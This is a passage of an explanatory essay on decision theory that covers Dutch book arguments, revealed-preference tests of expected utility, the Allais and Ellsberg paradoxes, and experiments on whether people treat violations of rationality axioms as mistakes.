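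None of this proves that credences ought to satisfy the axioms. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) treats a theorem of this kind as only the second of three premises. The argument also needs a premise connecting credences with bets, and one about why it is bad to be open to a loss that nobody may ever inflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* connects credences with bets by assuming that an agent with credence 0.51 in a statement will pay 51 cents for a one-dollar bet on it. But an agent with that credence who dislikes gambling might pay only 40 cents, so their betting prices would be a poor guide to what they believe.

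### Consistent credences can be wrong

A man in the Sahara who each day has credence 0.9 that it will rain and 0.1 that it will stay dry is safe from Dutch books. He will lose nearly every bet he makes on rain, but no bookmaker can be certain in advance that he will lose.

His credences are consistent but badly calibrated. Someone is calibrated if the events to which they give credence 0.6 happen 60 percent of the time, and likewise for other credences. An observer needs to know what happened to check calibration, but needs only the credences to check consistency. Andrews points out that a forecaster can also be calibrated without being consistent. For example, a forecaster might give 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to a dry day on each of 100 days, and half of those 200 forecasts would come true. If the forecaster also gives 0.6 to 200 football results, and 140 of them happen, then 240 of the 400 forecasts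 come true, which is 60 percent. The forecaster is calibrated overall, but a bookmaker could still take money from them every day.

Consistency has some connection with accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared distance of each credence from the truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever the weather. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 always score 0.50, which is slightly better. A theorem shows that for any inconsistent credences, some consistent ones are more accurate in every possible state. Other consistent credences can be less accurate. On a dry day, the man in the Sahara scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, far worse than the inconsistent forecaster's 0.52. Andrews cites research in which language models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, but the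 theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### When the observer knows neither credences nor utilities

Most people who insure a house or buy shares never state a credence. Their choices depend on both their beliefs and how much they value extra money, so an observer who sees only the choices has to separate the two.

Suppose Grace can buy claims that pay 1 dollar if it rains and claims that pay 1 dollar if it is dry. Both kinds cost the same, and she buys 2 rain claims and 8 dry ones. If she is maximising expected utility, the last cent she spends on each kind must do her equally much good. For every state s, this gives

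μ(s) · u′(x(s)) = λ · p(s),

where μ(s) is her credence in the state, x(s) is the money she will have in it, u′ is the utility of a little more money, p(s) is the price of a claim and λ is the utility of a little more to spend. If her utility is the logarithm of money, her credence in rain is 0.2. If it is the square root, her credence is 1/3. Her purchase fits both.

Two purchases can conflict, though. Hugo first faces a price of 2 dollars for rain claims and 1 dollar for dry ones, and buys 3 rain claims and 2 dry. Later rain claims cost 1 dollar and dry ones 2, and he buys 10 rain claims and 20 dry. He satisfies GARP, because he could not have afforded the second portfolio the first time. But if extra money is worth less to him the more he has, no single credence in rain explains both purchases. He first chose to have more money in rain than in dry weather even though rain claims cost twice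 as much, which makes sense only if his credence in rain was at least 2/3. He later chose to have more money in dry weather even though dry claims cost twice as much, so his credence in rain was at most 1/3. If he saw a weather forecast in between, he may have been right both times, but the test assumes that beliefs and utilities stay fixed.

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, extended this reasoning to any finite number of purchases and states. Their axiom is the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility, or SARSEU. Think of the record as a grid with a row for each purchase and a column for each state, where every cell contains a payoff and a price. Now list pairs of cells, (a₁, b₁), (a₂, b₂) and so on, such that

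- the payoff in each a is larger than the payoff in the b it is paired with,
- each state occurs as often among the a's as among the b's,
- each purchase occurs as often among the a's as among the b's.

The record satisfies SARSEU if, for every such list,

[p(a₁)/p(b₁)] × [p(a₂)/p(b₂)] × … × [p(aₙ)/p(bₙ)] ≤ 1.

In words, an agent that passes the test can't keep choosing larger payoffs where they cost more, once the effects of its beliefs and budgets cancel out. This follows from substituting μ · u′/λ for each price. The second and third conditions make every μ and every λ cancel, leaving a product of ratios of u′. None of these ratios exceeds 1, because extra money is worth less to someone who already has more. For Hugo, we pair his 3 dollars in rain with his 2 in dry weather, and his later 20 in dry weather with his 10 in rain. The product of the price ratios is 2 × 2 = 4, which exceeds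 1, so he fails.

To apply the axiom, an observer needs to know the portfolios the agent bought and the prices of a claim on each state, but not the probabilities of the states. The payoffs must be in money. Echenique and Saito prove that a record satisfies SARSEU if and only if some credence function that gives every state a positive probability and some increasing, concave utility function together make every purchase optimal. They also give an efficient algorithm for checking the axiom. As Grace's purchase shows, more than one such pair of functions may fit the same record.

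Failing the test doesn't prove that the agent's beliefs conflict either. The theorem requires concave utility, so it doesn't cover people who like risk. And Hugo would pass a weaker version of the axiom that allows for agents who value money differently in different states, such as someone who needs more of it when it rains.

Andrews proposes a score for near misses that works much like the CCEI. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a factor e, and the score is the largest e at which no violation remains. Hugo's score is 2/3, because at that factor the 3 dollars in his first comparison become 2 and the comparison no longer counts.

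### Expected utility with known chances

When people violate expected utility, researchers usually suspect the independence axiom, the one at issue in Allais's pair of choices. In *Ever Since Allais* (2025, since published in the *Journal of Political Economy*), Dembo, Kariv and colleagues tested all the axioms together. They gave 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA 50 choices each. The set-up was much like that of the Dutch experiment, but with three accounts instead of two. The students knew that each account had a one-in-three chance of being the one that paid.

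Because the students knew the chances, the researchers didn't have to infer their credences. They computed three versions of the CCEI for each student. The basic version allows any utility function that increases with the payoffs. A stricter version adds stochastic dominance, which rules out choosing a portfolio when another available one gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. When the chances are equal, a student violates dominance by putting more tokens in a more expensive account than in a cheaper one. The mirror images in the Dutch experiment exposed the same mistake. The strictest version requires students to maximize expected utility, but their utility functions need not be concave.

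Of the 168 students, 27 (16.1 percent) had a perfect basic score, but nobody had a perfect score on either of the stricter versions. The share scoring above 0.95 was 63.1 percent on the basic version, 28.0 percent with dominance and 16.1 percent with expected utility. The average score was 0.875 with dominance and 0.852 with expected utility. So the typical student was already well short of a perfect score with dominance, and requiring expected utility lowered the score only a little more. For 143 students (85.1 percent), the gap between a perfect score and the dominance score was larger than the further drop from requiring expected utility.

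Most theories that try to repair expected utility by weakening independence keep transitivity and dominance, so they can explain only the small remaining gap. Theories that give people complete but cyclical preferences don't help either, because they can explain only cycles of more than two choices, and every student who violated GARP did so in at least one pair of choices.

Dembo and colleagues checked whether respecting dominance is enough to bring choices close to expected utility, in which case the result would mean little. They simulated choosers who always respected dominance but otherwise chose at random. Just over 20 percent scored above 0.9 for expected utility. With two accounts instead of three, more than 80 percent did, so an experiment like the Dutch one would have been a weak test of expected utility.

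### The manager and the sceptic

So far the agent has had one credence function. But many real decisions concern events to which nobody can assign a precise probability, a kind of uncertainty economists call ambiguity. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, ask when someone who decides for others, such as an investment fund manager, can justify a set of decisions made under ambiguity. They imagine that she decides however she likes, by intuition, advice or guesswork, and only afterwards has to produce beliefs that would support her decisions.

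Suppose global warming has two possible long-run effects, and the manager has three investments to choose from. The first yields utility 1 under the first effect and 0 under the second, or (1, 0) for short. The second yields (0, 1), and the third yields 0.4 for certain. She chooses the third. If her credence in the first effect is p, the first investment has expected utility p and the second has 1 − p. Her choice is optimal only if both are at most 0.4, which is impossible because they add up to 1.

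Gilboa and Samuelson describe the dispute as a game between the manager and a sceptic. The manager states what each investment is worth to her, and she wins if she can name a probability that gives every investment exactly that expected utility. The sceptic wins by finding a combination of investments, with negative amounts for those sold, that is worth less in every state than her valuations imply. A version of the fundamental theorem of finance implies that exactly one of them can win.

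Suppose the manager values all three investments at 0.4. The sceptic buys one unit of the sure investment and sells half a unit of each of the others. By her valuations this combination is worth 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, but it pays 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 in both states. This is essentially the Dutch book against the man with credences of 0.4 and 0.4.

The manager can answer that she has a range of probabilities, from 0.4 to 0.6, rather than a single one she trusts, and that she values each investment at its lowest expected utility in that range. The worst case for (1, 0) is a probability of 0.4, and the worst case for (0, 1) is 0.6. Both investments are then worth 0.4 to her, the same as the sure one, so choosing the sure one is justified. If her range extended both below 0.4 and above 0.6, she would strictly prefer the sure investment. This rule is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and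 David Schmeidler proposed in 1989.

Gilboa and Samuelson prove that some set of probabilities justifies the manager's valuations under this rule if and only if the sceptic can't win while selling at most one of the investments. His winning combination sells two, and it isn't allowed because the two risky investments offset each other's risk. Half of each pays 0.5 for certain, so the manager values them more highly together than apart.

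Even under the more lenient rules, someone who values (1, 0) and (0, 1) at 0.6 each loses, like the man with too much credence in both rain and dry weather. The sceptic can show this without selling him anything, by pointing out that one unit of each costs 1.2 in total and pays 1. No set of probabilities gives both a worst-case expected value of 0.6.

The manager's choices are also open to objection. If she tossed a coin to choose between the two risky investments, her expected utility would be 0.5 whatever the effect of global warming, which is more than a sure 0.4. She could reply that once the coin has landed, she will be holding a risky investment that she values at 0.4. People seem to differ on this. *Ever since Ellsberg* cites an experiment in which paying participants for one randomly chosen decision roughly halved their measured aversion to ambiguity. About half of the ambiguity-averse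 participants considered their decisions and the random draw together, in effect using the draw as the manager would use the coin.

The manager is therefore inconsistent if rationality requires expected utility with a single credence function, but consistent if it requires only maxmin expected utility. Either verdict means little unless we know which axioms were used, since weaker axioms allow more behaviour to pass. Gilboa and Samuelson's test also takes the manager's utilities as given and puts no limits on her beliefs. As they acknowledge, some beliefs would justify paying for a preemptive strike on Mars. A sceptic can rule out such beliefs by requiring her to accept certain valuations from the start.

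### Choices with unknown chances

People do choose like the manager. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies a credence in black below 1/3 and the second implies a credence in yellow below 1/3, yet the two credences must add up to 2/3. These people also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, and changing that shared payoff reverses their ranking. Maxmin expected utility permits both choices, since each avoids a bet whose chances are unknown.

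*Ever since Ellsberg*, by the same four economists as *Ever Since Allais*, applies that paper's method to this kind of uncertainty. The data come from an earlier experiment in which 154 people also made 50 choices each, deciding how much to put in each of three accounts. They knew that one account had a one-in-three chance of paying, but not how the remaining two-thirds chance was split between the other two. They could avoid the ambiguity by putting equal amounts in those two accounts.

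When people did not know the chances, their basic CCEI scores and their scores for expected utility were statistically indistinguishable from those in the experiment with known chances. The two experiments differed in how much a more permissive theory could improve on expected utility. The table gives the share of people who scored above each of two thresholds under each theory.

| What the theory allows | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
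|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal credences | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Any utility function that respects dominance, with equal credences | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| A weighted average of the best and worst cases | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Any utility function that respects dominance and treats the two unknown accounts alike | 68.2% | 38.3% |

The last row covers every theory in the study that uses a set of probabilities. For 80 of the 154 people, moving from expected utility to this class closed more than half of the distance to a perfect score. One participant nearly always put equal amounts in the two unknown accounts. These choices look erratic under expected utility, where they scored 0.66, but are almost entirely consistent with the class in the last row, where they scored 0.928. The score for utility functions of any kind was 0.943.

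A more permissive theory always fits at least as well as a stricter one, so the researchers checked whether the extra freedom alone explained the improvement. They simulated choosers who had equal credences and respected dominance except for random errors. Allowing a set of probabilities raised the simulated choosers' scores less than it raised the scores of real people with similar scores. Among single credence functions, equal credences fitted the participants about as well as any, so the participants were not simply convinced that one unknown account was more likely to pay.

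The theory in the third row values a portfolio at

(2/3)α · u(lower) + (1/3) · u(known) + (2/3)(1 − α) · u(higher),

where "lower" and "higher" are the smaller and larger payoffs from the two unknown accounts, "known" is the payoff from the account with the known chance, and α measures pessimism. When α is 1/2, the formula reduces to expected utility with equal credences. The values of α that fitted best were mostly between 0.45 and 0.65, with a median just above 1/2, so aversion to ambiguity was mild on average.

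Even a perfect fit to this formula would not identify the person's beliefs. Suppose someone's choices fit α = 3/4, which puts a weight of 1/2 on the lower payoff and 1/6 on the higher one. They may consider every split of the unknown two-thirds possible and give the worst case three times the weight of the best. Or they may be sure that each unknown account has a chance between 1/6 and 1/2, and consider only the worst case. The first explanation involves wider uncertainty and the second more pessimism, but both predict the same choice from every budget in the experiment.

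## Agents who find their own choices inconsistent

An agent that finds a conflict in its own choices can revise them, while an outside observer can only record the conflict. Savage had this use of the axioms in mind when he spoke of policing his own decisions. How agents resolve a conflict is also evidence about what they want. If people resolve it the same way however they learn of it, the choice they give up was probably a mistake, and the one they keep may be what they wanted all along. If the result depends on how someone presents the conflict to them, they may have had no settled preference.

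### How Savage changed his mind

In May 1952, over lunch at a conference in Paris, Maurice Allais asked Savage to choose between two gambles, and then between two more. The first pair was

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain
- Gamble 2: a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing

and the second pair was

- Gamble 3: an 11 percent chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing
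- Gamble 4: a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing.

Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) reconstructs the episode from his own account. Savage thought that many people choose Gamble 1 because the chance of winning a very large fortune instead of a large one doesn't make up for even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second pair, the chances of winning are nearly the same, so the gamble with the bigger prize looks better.

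No utility function is consistent with both choices. Let $0 have utility 0, $500,000 have utility u and $2,500,000 have utility 1. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires u > 0.1 + 0.89u, which means u > 10/11. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.1 > 0.11u, which means u < 10/11.

Savage could have given up his axioms. He first tried looking at the gambles in another way, as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets.

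| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, it makes no difference which gamble Savage chose from either pair. If one of the first eleven comes up, both pairs offer the same choice, between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept his preference for Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his original choices.

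It is not obvious what the error was. Savage's only explanation is another example, about a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling to the man, but he realises that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Savage concludes that the temptation was a mistake. One could just as well conclude that $93.85 seems like more than it is when considered alone. As Dietrich and colleagues point out, Savage never explains why one comparison is right and the other wrong.

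Savage had not misread the gambles either, since Allais stated every prize and probability. The table adds only which tickets win which prize, and in Savage's own theory that makes no difference as long as the probabilities stay the same. If he had let Gamble 3 win on tickets 1 to 11 and Gamble 4 on tickets 12 to 21, the second pair would have looked nothing like the first, and the table would not have led him to the argument that changed his mind. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that he endorsed his new preference because he approved of the way he had laid out the problem. That layout was natural to him because his theory describes acts in the same form, but other people may not approve of it.

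### Whose verdict counts

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who proposed maxmin expected utility, let the agent judge whether their own behaviour is rational. In Gilboa's version of the definition, behaviour is rational for a person if they don't wish to change it after being shown an analysis of it. By this standard, Savage's lunchtime choices were irrational for him but would be rational for anyone who studied the table and kept them. The standard is lenient, since a person's choices also qualify as rational if they keep them only because they didn't understand the analysis.

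Savage thought of the sure-thing principle as something like a rule of logic. As Dietrich and colleagues read him, he felt obliged to give it up only if he himself, rather than other people, still endorsed a preference that violated it after careful reflection. Allais disagreed with Savage about the principle itself. According to Mongin (2017), Allais meant his gambles as an argument about what is rational, and they inspired a short series of experiments in the 1970s that asked people to give reasons for their choices.

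The disagreement matters for policy. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote that people normally correct such anomalies once they realise their preferences are inconsistent. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein later defended "nudges", policies that steer people towards certain options, by arguing that nudges make people better off by their own judgement. When a nudge pushes people towards satisfying an axiom, this defence works only if they would themselves call their violations mistakes.

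### Arguing with people about their choices

Paul Slovic and Tversky had already tested this in 1974, with 29 people and hypothetical money. According to Dietrich and colleagues, 59 percent of them made the Allais choices. These people then read a fictional author's argument for the sure-thing principle, while the rest read another fictional author's defence of the Allais choices. Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and the defence of the Allais choices was slightly more persuasive.

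A sample of 29 is too small to support much, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger experiments by the economists Humphrey and Kruse (2024 and 2025) in which violations also persisted. In the first, 147 people chose between gambles for real money, with the prizes laid out by ticket number as in Savage's table. Before they read any argument, 60 of them violated the sure-thing principle, about half in Allais's direction and half in the opposite one. Afterwards 61 violated it, 50 of them in Allais's direction. The total hardly changed because 32 people stopped violating the principle after reading the case for it, while 33 started after reading the case against it.

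Many people therefore changed their minds, and by Gilboa's standard the 33 who started violating the principle had been irrational while they satisfied it. But everyone read only the argument against their own choices, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the people in each group discovered what they really preferred or were persuaded to change their preferences.

Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) quotes a review of 81 experiments from 29 studies that describes the Allais pattern as fragile, which may explain why it was missing at the start. The pattern is most likely to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see the gambles as lists of probabilities. Savage saw his gambles as a list of probabilities, with large hypothetical payoffs.

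People revise more readily when the conflict is between their own answers. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked 596 students questions about risky choices in more than one form. One form might give a gamble's overall chances, while another might split the gamble into stages, so that winning the first stage only gave the student a chance in the next. If independence holds, the form should not affect their answers. After the students had answered the versions separately, the researchers showed them both together. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, the students revised their answers towards what independence implies.

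### Letting people pick their axioms

Those students saw where their answers conflicted, but nobody asked them whether they accepted the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, began with that question. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six axioms, which the researchers drew as simple diagrams with coloured circles for lotteries. Three were transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance. The others were

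- irrelevant alternatives: someone who picks p from p, q and r also picks p when only p and q are available
- branch independence: if two lotteries have a part in common, replacing it with a different common part doesn't change which one the person picks
- repetition: someone who picks p over q once will pick it again.

Branch independence is the condition that the Allais choices violate. In Savage's table, the common part is what tickets 12 to 100 pay.

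Participants who endorsed an axiom let it make a choice for them. If someone endorsed transitivity and picked A over B and B over C, the computer could pick A over C on their behalf and pay them accordingly. To check that people were not just agreeing with any rule they saw, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that picks C over A in the same situation. Participants endorsed the axioms about 85 percent of the time and their opposites about 11 percent of the time.

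The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had taken many of these choices from earlier studies because people tend to violate the axioms when making them. Participants who had endorsed an axiom violated it 30 percent of the time, and those who had not endorsed it violated it 24 percent of the time, a difference that was not significant. The researchers then showed participants each conflict between an axiom they had endorsed and their choices. Participants could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was.

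| Axiom | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

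In the remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still violated the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent as choices that people themselves regarded as mistakes. They suspect that people left many of the other conflicts alone because they were tired. People left 31 percent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40 percent at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version where it cost a dollar not to use an axiom, the figures were 33 and 65 percent, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

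Some people may change their choices to fit any rule they have endorsed, just to be consistent. The opposite rules provide a check on this. When people's choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices in only 20 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 35 percent. This supports Nielsen and Rehbeck's interpretation, at least for the six axioms taken together.

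This support does not extend to independence. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite in 31 percent as well. The researchers attribute this partly to less attentive participants. Even so, the equal rates suggest that participants were not strongly attached to either rule.

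Bayle and colleagues therefore reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, weighting participants equally regardless of how many violations they had. They found that people changed their choices significantly more often for the axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives alone, with 451 people online. In it, 78 percent endorsed the axiom, but 51 percent also endorsed its opposite, compared with 12 percent in the original laboratory experiment. Among people who endorsed a rule and violated it, the average person corrected 21 percent of their violations of the axiom and 7 percent of their violations of the opposite, so the effect held up but was considerably smaller than in the laboratory.

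Bayle and colleagues conclude that people don't see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. The evidence is fairly strong for independence, because the online experiment recorded hundreds of violations, but it is weak for repetition and branch independence. Few people endorsed the opposites of those two rules, so the laboratory data contain only seven and eight violations of the opposite rules, respectively, and a comparison with so few cases could easily miss a real difference. People also changed their choices in 79 percent of their conflicts with repetition, which looks more like correcting mistakes than rejecting the axiom.

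Complexity might also explain the pattern. The diagrams for independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance all mixed lotteries together, and Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a violation of such a rule even when someone points it out. A person who leaves a conflict unresolved for this reason has not rejected the axiom.

### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a modified version of the same design. They tested 237 people, mainly undergraduates, at the University of Bonn on transitivity, stochastic dominance and branch independence, but not on independence. They also tested a fourth axiom, which requires people to treat two lotteries alike if they offer the same prizes with the same chances.

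They suspected that the original design had made the axioms look too appealing. Almost any sensible rule looks attractive next to a nonsensical opposite, and an abstract diagram doesn't show why someone might want to break it. So they dropped the opposite rules and called each axiom a "choice assistant" instead of a decision rule. They also showed what both lotteries would pay for each number the computer might draw. One pair had these payoffs in euros:

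| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

The first lottery stochastically dominates the second, because both have a 20 percent chance of paying €30 and the first is more likely to pay €9. But if a number in the last column comes up, someone who chose the first lottery gets nothing and sees that the second would have paid €30. A person who expects to regret that may have a reason to choose the second.

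At the end, everyone reviewed all their choices, whether or not these conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and changing their choices to fit it. They called it intentional if the person ended up declining the axiom and still violated it. The 237 people and four axioms gave 948 cases. In 59 percent the person never violated the axiom, in 16 percent the behaviour was hard to interpret, and 25 percent were clear violations. About 70 percent of the clear violations were intentional. The intentional share ranged from 45 percent for stochastic dominance to 91 percent for branch independence, the axiom that Savage changed his own choices to satisfy.

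Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed the axiom, so their figures exclude anyone who rejected it from the start and acted accordingly. When Herweg and colleagues left out the same people, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. It fell from 73 to 43 percent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 percent for stochastic dominance.

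How the lotteries were displayed seems to matter less. Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people the plain lists of prizes and chances that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used. Nobody violated stochastic dominance, which is easy to spot in that format. But for the other three axioms, between 71 and 87 percent of the clear violations were still intentional.

The presentation of the axioms may have mattered more. In Bonn, 68 percent of people endorsed transitivity and 40 percent endorsed branch independence, compared with 83 and 82 percent in Ohio. The missing opposite rules, the new name, the more precise diagrams or the different participants could explain the difference, and no experiment has yet separated these explanations.

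Both classifications also depend on what it means to decline an axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule, and expects to follow it anyway, has no strong reason to hand over their choice. If such a person declined the axiom, violated it by accident and changed nothing at the end, Herweg and colleagues would count the violation as intentional. In 29 percent of the intentional cases, the person changed their mind about the axiom between the first stage and the last, which is good evidence of a considered rejection. In the other 71 percent, the person declined the axiom at both stages. Many of them may well have rejected it, but some may just not have wanted an assistant.

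The experiments with Dr S and Dr A differ from both of these designs because participants read reasons for and against the axiom in a particular decision. Someone can like a rule in the abstract and still think that a particular case is an exception. Gilboa and others have argued that this is not strange, and that people who face such a conflict sometimes keep the rule and sometimes keep the decision.

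### Which choice to reverse

Even if everyone who saw a conflict between their choices removed it, the axioms would not determine how they should do so. Herweg and colleagues used three lotteries, adapted from an earlier experiment, that illustrate this.

- A pays €9 for certain.
- B pays €14 with a 70 percent chance and €3 otherwise.
- C pays €24 with a 40 percent chance and €5 otherwise.

In the earlier experiment, which used half these amounts in pounds, 21 of 100 people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose a woman with these preferences wants to satisfy transitivity. She can do so by reversing any one of the three, but each reversal puts a different lottery on top. If she changes her mind about A and B, her ranking becomes B, C, A. Changing her mind about B and C gives C, A, B, and changing it about C and A gives A, B, C.

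Her other preferences may help her choose which preference to change. If she also prefers A to some lottery D, and D to B, then deciding that B is better than A would create a new cycle, in which she prefers B to A, A to D, and D to B. That is a reason to repair the first cycle by changing a different preference, but there are still two ways to do so.

The independence of irrelevant alternatives axiom raises the same problem. Someone who picked p from p, q and r, but q when only p and q were available, can satisfy the axiom by switching to p in the smaller set, or to q or r in the larger one. Nielsen and Rehbeck count all of these as corrections. In their experiment, one choice between two lotteries could conflict with several choices from sets of three. Bayle and colleagues changed the lotteries in their version because it was unclear which choice a person ought to revise.

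We can say that a repair uncovers what the woman wanted all along only if we know which of her three judgements was the mistake, and that depends on how she formed them. Dietrich and colleagues contrast such cases with ordinary errors of reasoning. Someone who adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853 has made a mistake by their own standards, and will find it in the tens column if they check each one. Some violations are like this. Bayle and colleagues suspect that most transitivity violations in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three sets of lotteries were lapses of attention, because one lottery was clearly better than the others. A person who corrects such a lapse is probably returning to a preference they already had.

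Savage could find no such slip in his own case. He wrote that when he notices a cycle among three of his preferences, he feels uncomfortable, as he would about a logical contradiction, and finds that at least one of them is "not a preference at all, at any rate ...". The remark suggests both that he has discovered something about himself ("not a preference at all") and that he has changed ("not any more").

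Other evidence fits the idea that people sometimes form a preference while repairing a conflict. One of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they ended up changing them all to follow the rule. This person may have had no settled preference between those lotteries and used the axiom to form one. If so, the axiom was useful, but an observer would be wrong to treat the result as a preference the person had held before.

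The people who side with the axiom are not especially reflective either. In the online experiment, participants took a test of how well they resist intuitive but wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence in 36 percent of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17 percent. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27 percent and dropped the axiom in 30 percent. If people had an underlying preference for satisfying independence, and careful thought revealed it, the better scorers should have favoured the axiom more.

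### What reasoning can and cannot change

An agent that knows which preference it wants to lose may still be unable to get rid of it by reasoning. The philosopher John Broome describes reasoning as a process in which a person calls some of their attitudes to mind, follows a rule that seems right to them, and arrives at a new attitude. Using a formal version of this account, Dietrich and colleagues proved that reasoning can achieve some requirements of rationality but not others.

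A man who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa can reason his way to preferring tea to cocoa, as transitivity requires. But if he already prefers cocoa to tea, he then has two opposite preferences, and reasoning can't remove either because it only adds attitudes. If he neither prefers a job in Oslo to one in Lisbon nor is indifferent between them, completeness requires him to prefer the one in Lisbon. He can't reason his way to that preference, because reasoning has to start from attitudes he has, not from ones he lacks.

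Savage's change of mind follows this pattern. Looking at the table, he found that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 assuming one of the first eleven tickets came up, and was indifferent assuming none did. From this he reasoned to an overall preference for Gamble 3. But he also still had his preference for Gamble 4 from lunch, so he now had two opposite preferences. The older one faded, but he didn't remove it by reasoning. In someone else the new preference might have faded, or the old one might have returned as soon as they looked at Allais's list of probabilities again.

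Savage also used the sure-thing principle as a rule, and it seemed right to him each time. He didn't reason from the belief that rationality required him to satisfy it. Broome stresses that accepting a requirement doesn't by itself give anyone a rule for meeting it. This may partly explain why people in Ohio and Bonn who endorsed an axiom violated it about as often as people who didn't endorse it.

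All of this assumes that the agent has noticed the conflict. Savage noticed his because Allais put both pairs of gambles in front of him. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking objected that theories of rational belief expect people to see every logical consequence of what they believe, which nobody can do. Strictly, the axioms of probability require credence 1 in every logical or mathematical truth and 0 in its negation. Yet someone who doesn't know the thousandth digit of π can sensibly have credence 0.1 that it is a 7, and then change that credence after calculating the digit, without observing anything new about the world.

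Preferences have consequences that are just as easy to miss. Someone who made 33 choices and wanted to find cycles of three would have to check 5,456 combinations, and would still miss any longer cycles. Checking credences for Dutch books can be harder still. Any real agent therefore examines only a few of its choices together, either those it happens to compare or those that someone like Allais shows it.

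## What agents can learn about their preferences by introspection

A woman choosing between jobs in Oslo and Lisbon would normally just ask herself which she prefers. This is introspection, which means learning about one's own internal states by a route that outside observers lack. In experiments, though, people often misreport the reasons for their choices, and some seem to have no settled preference until someone asks for one. If introspection always gave complete and correct answers, agents might still use consistency axioms to catch slips, but they wouldn't need them to discover their preferences.

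### Explaining one's own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

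In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Those who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such cues, the memorised words doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

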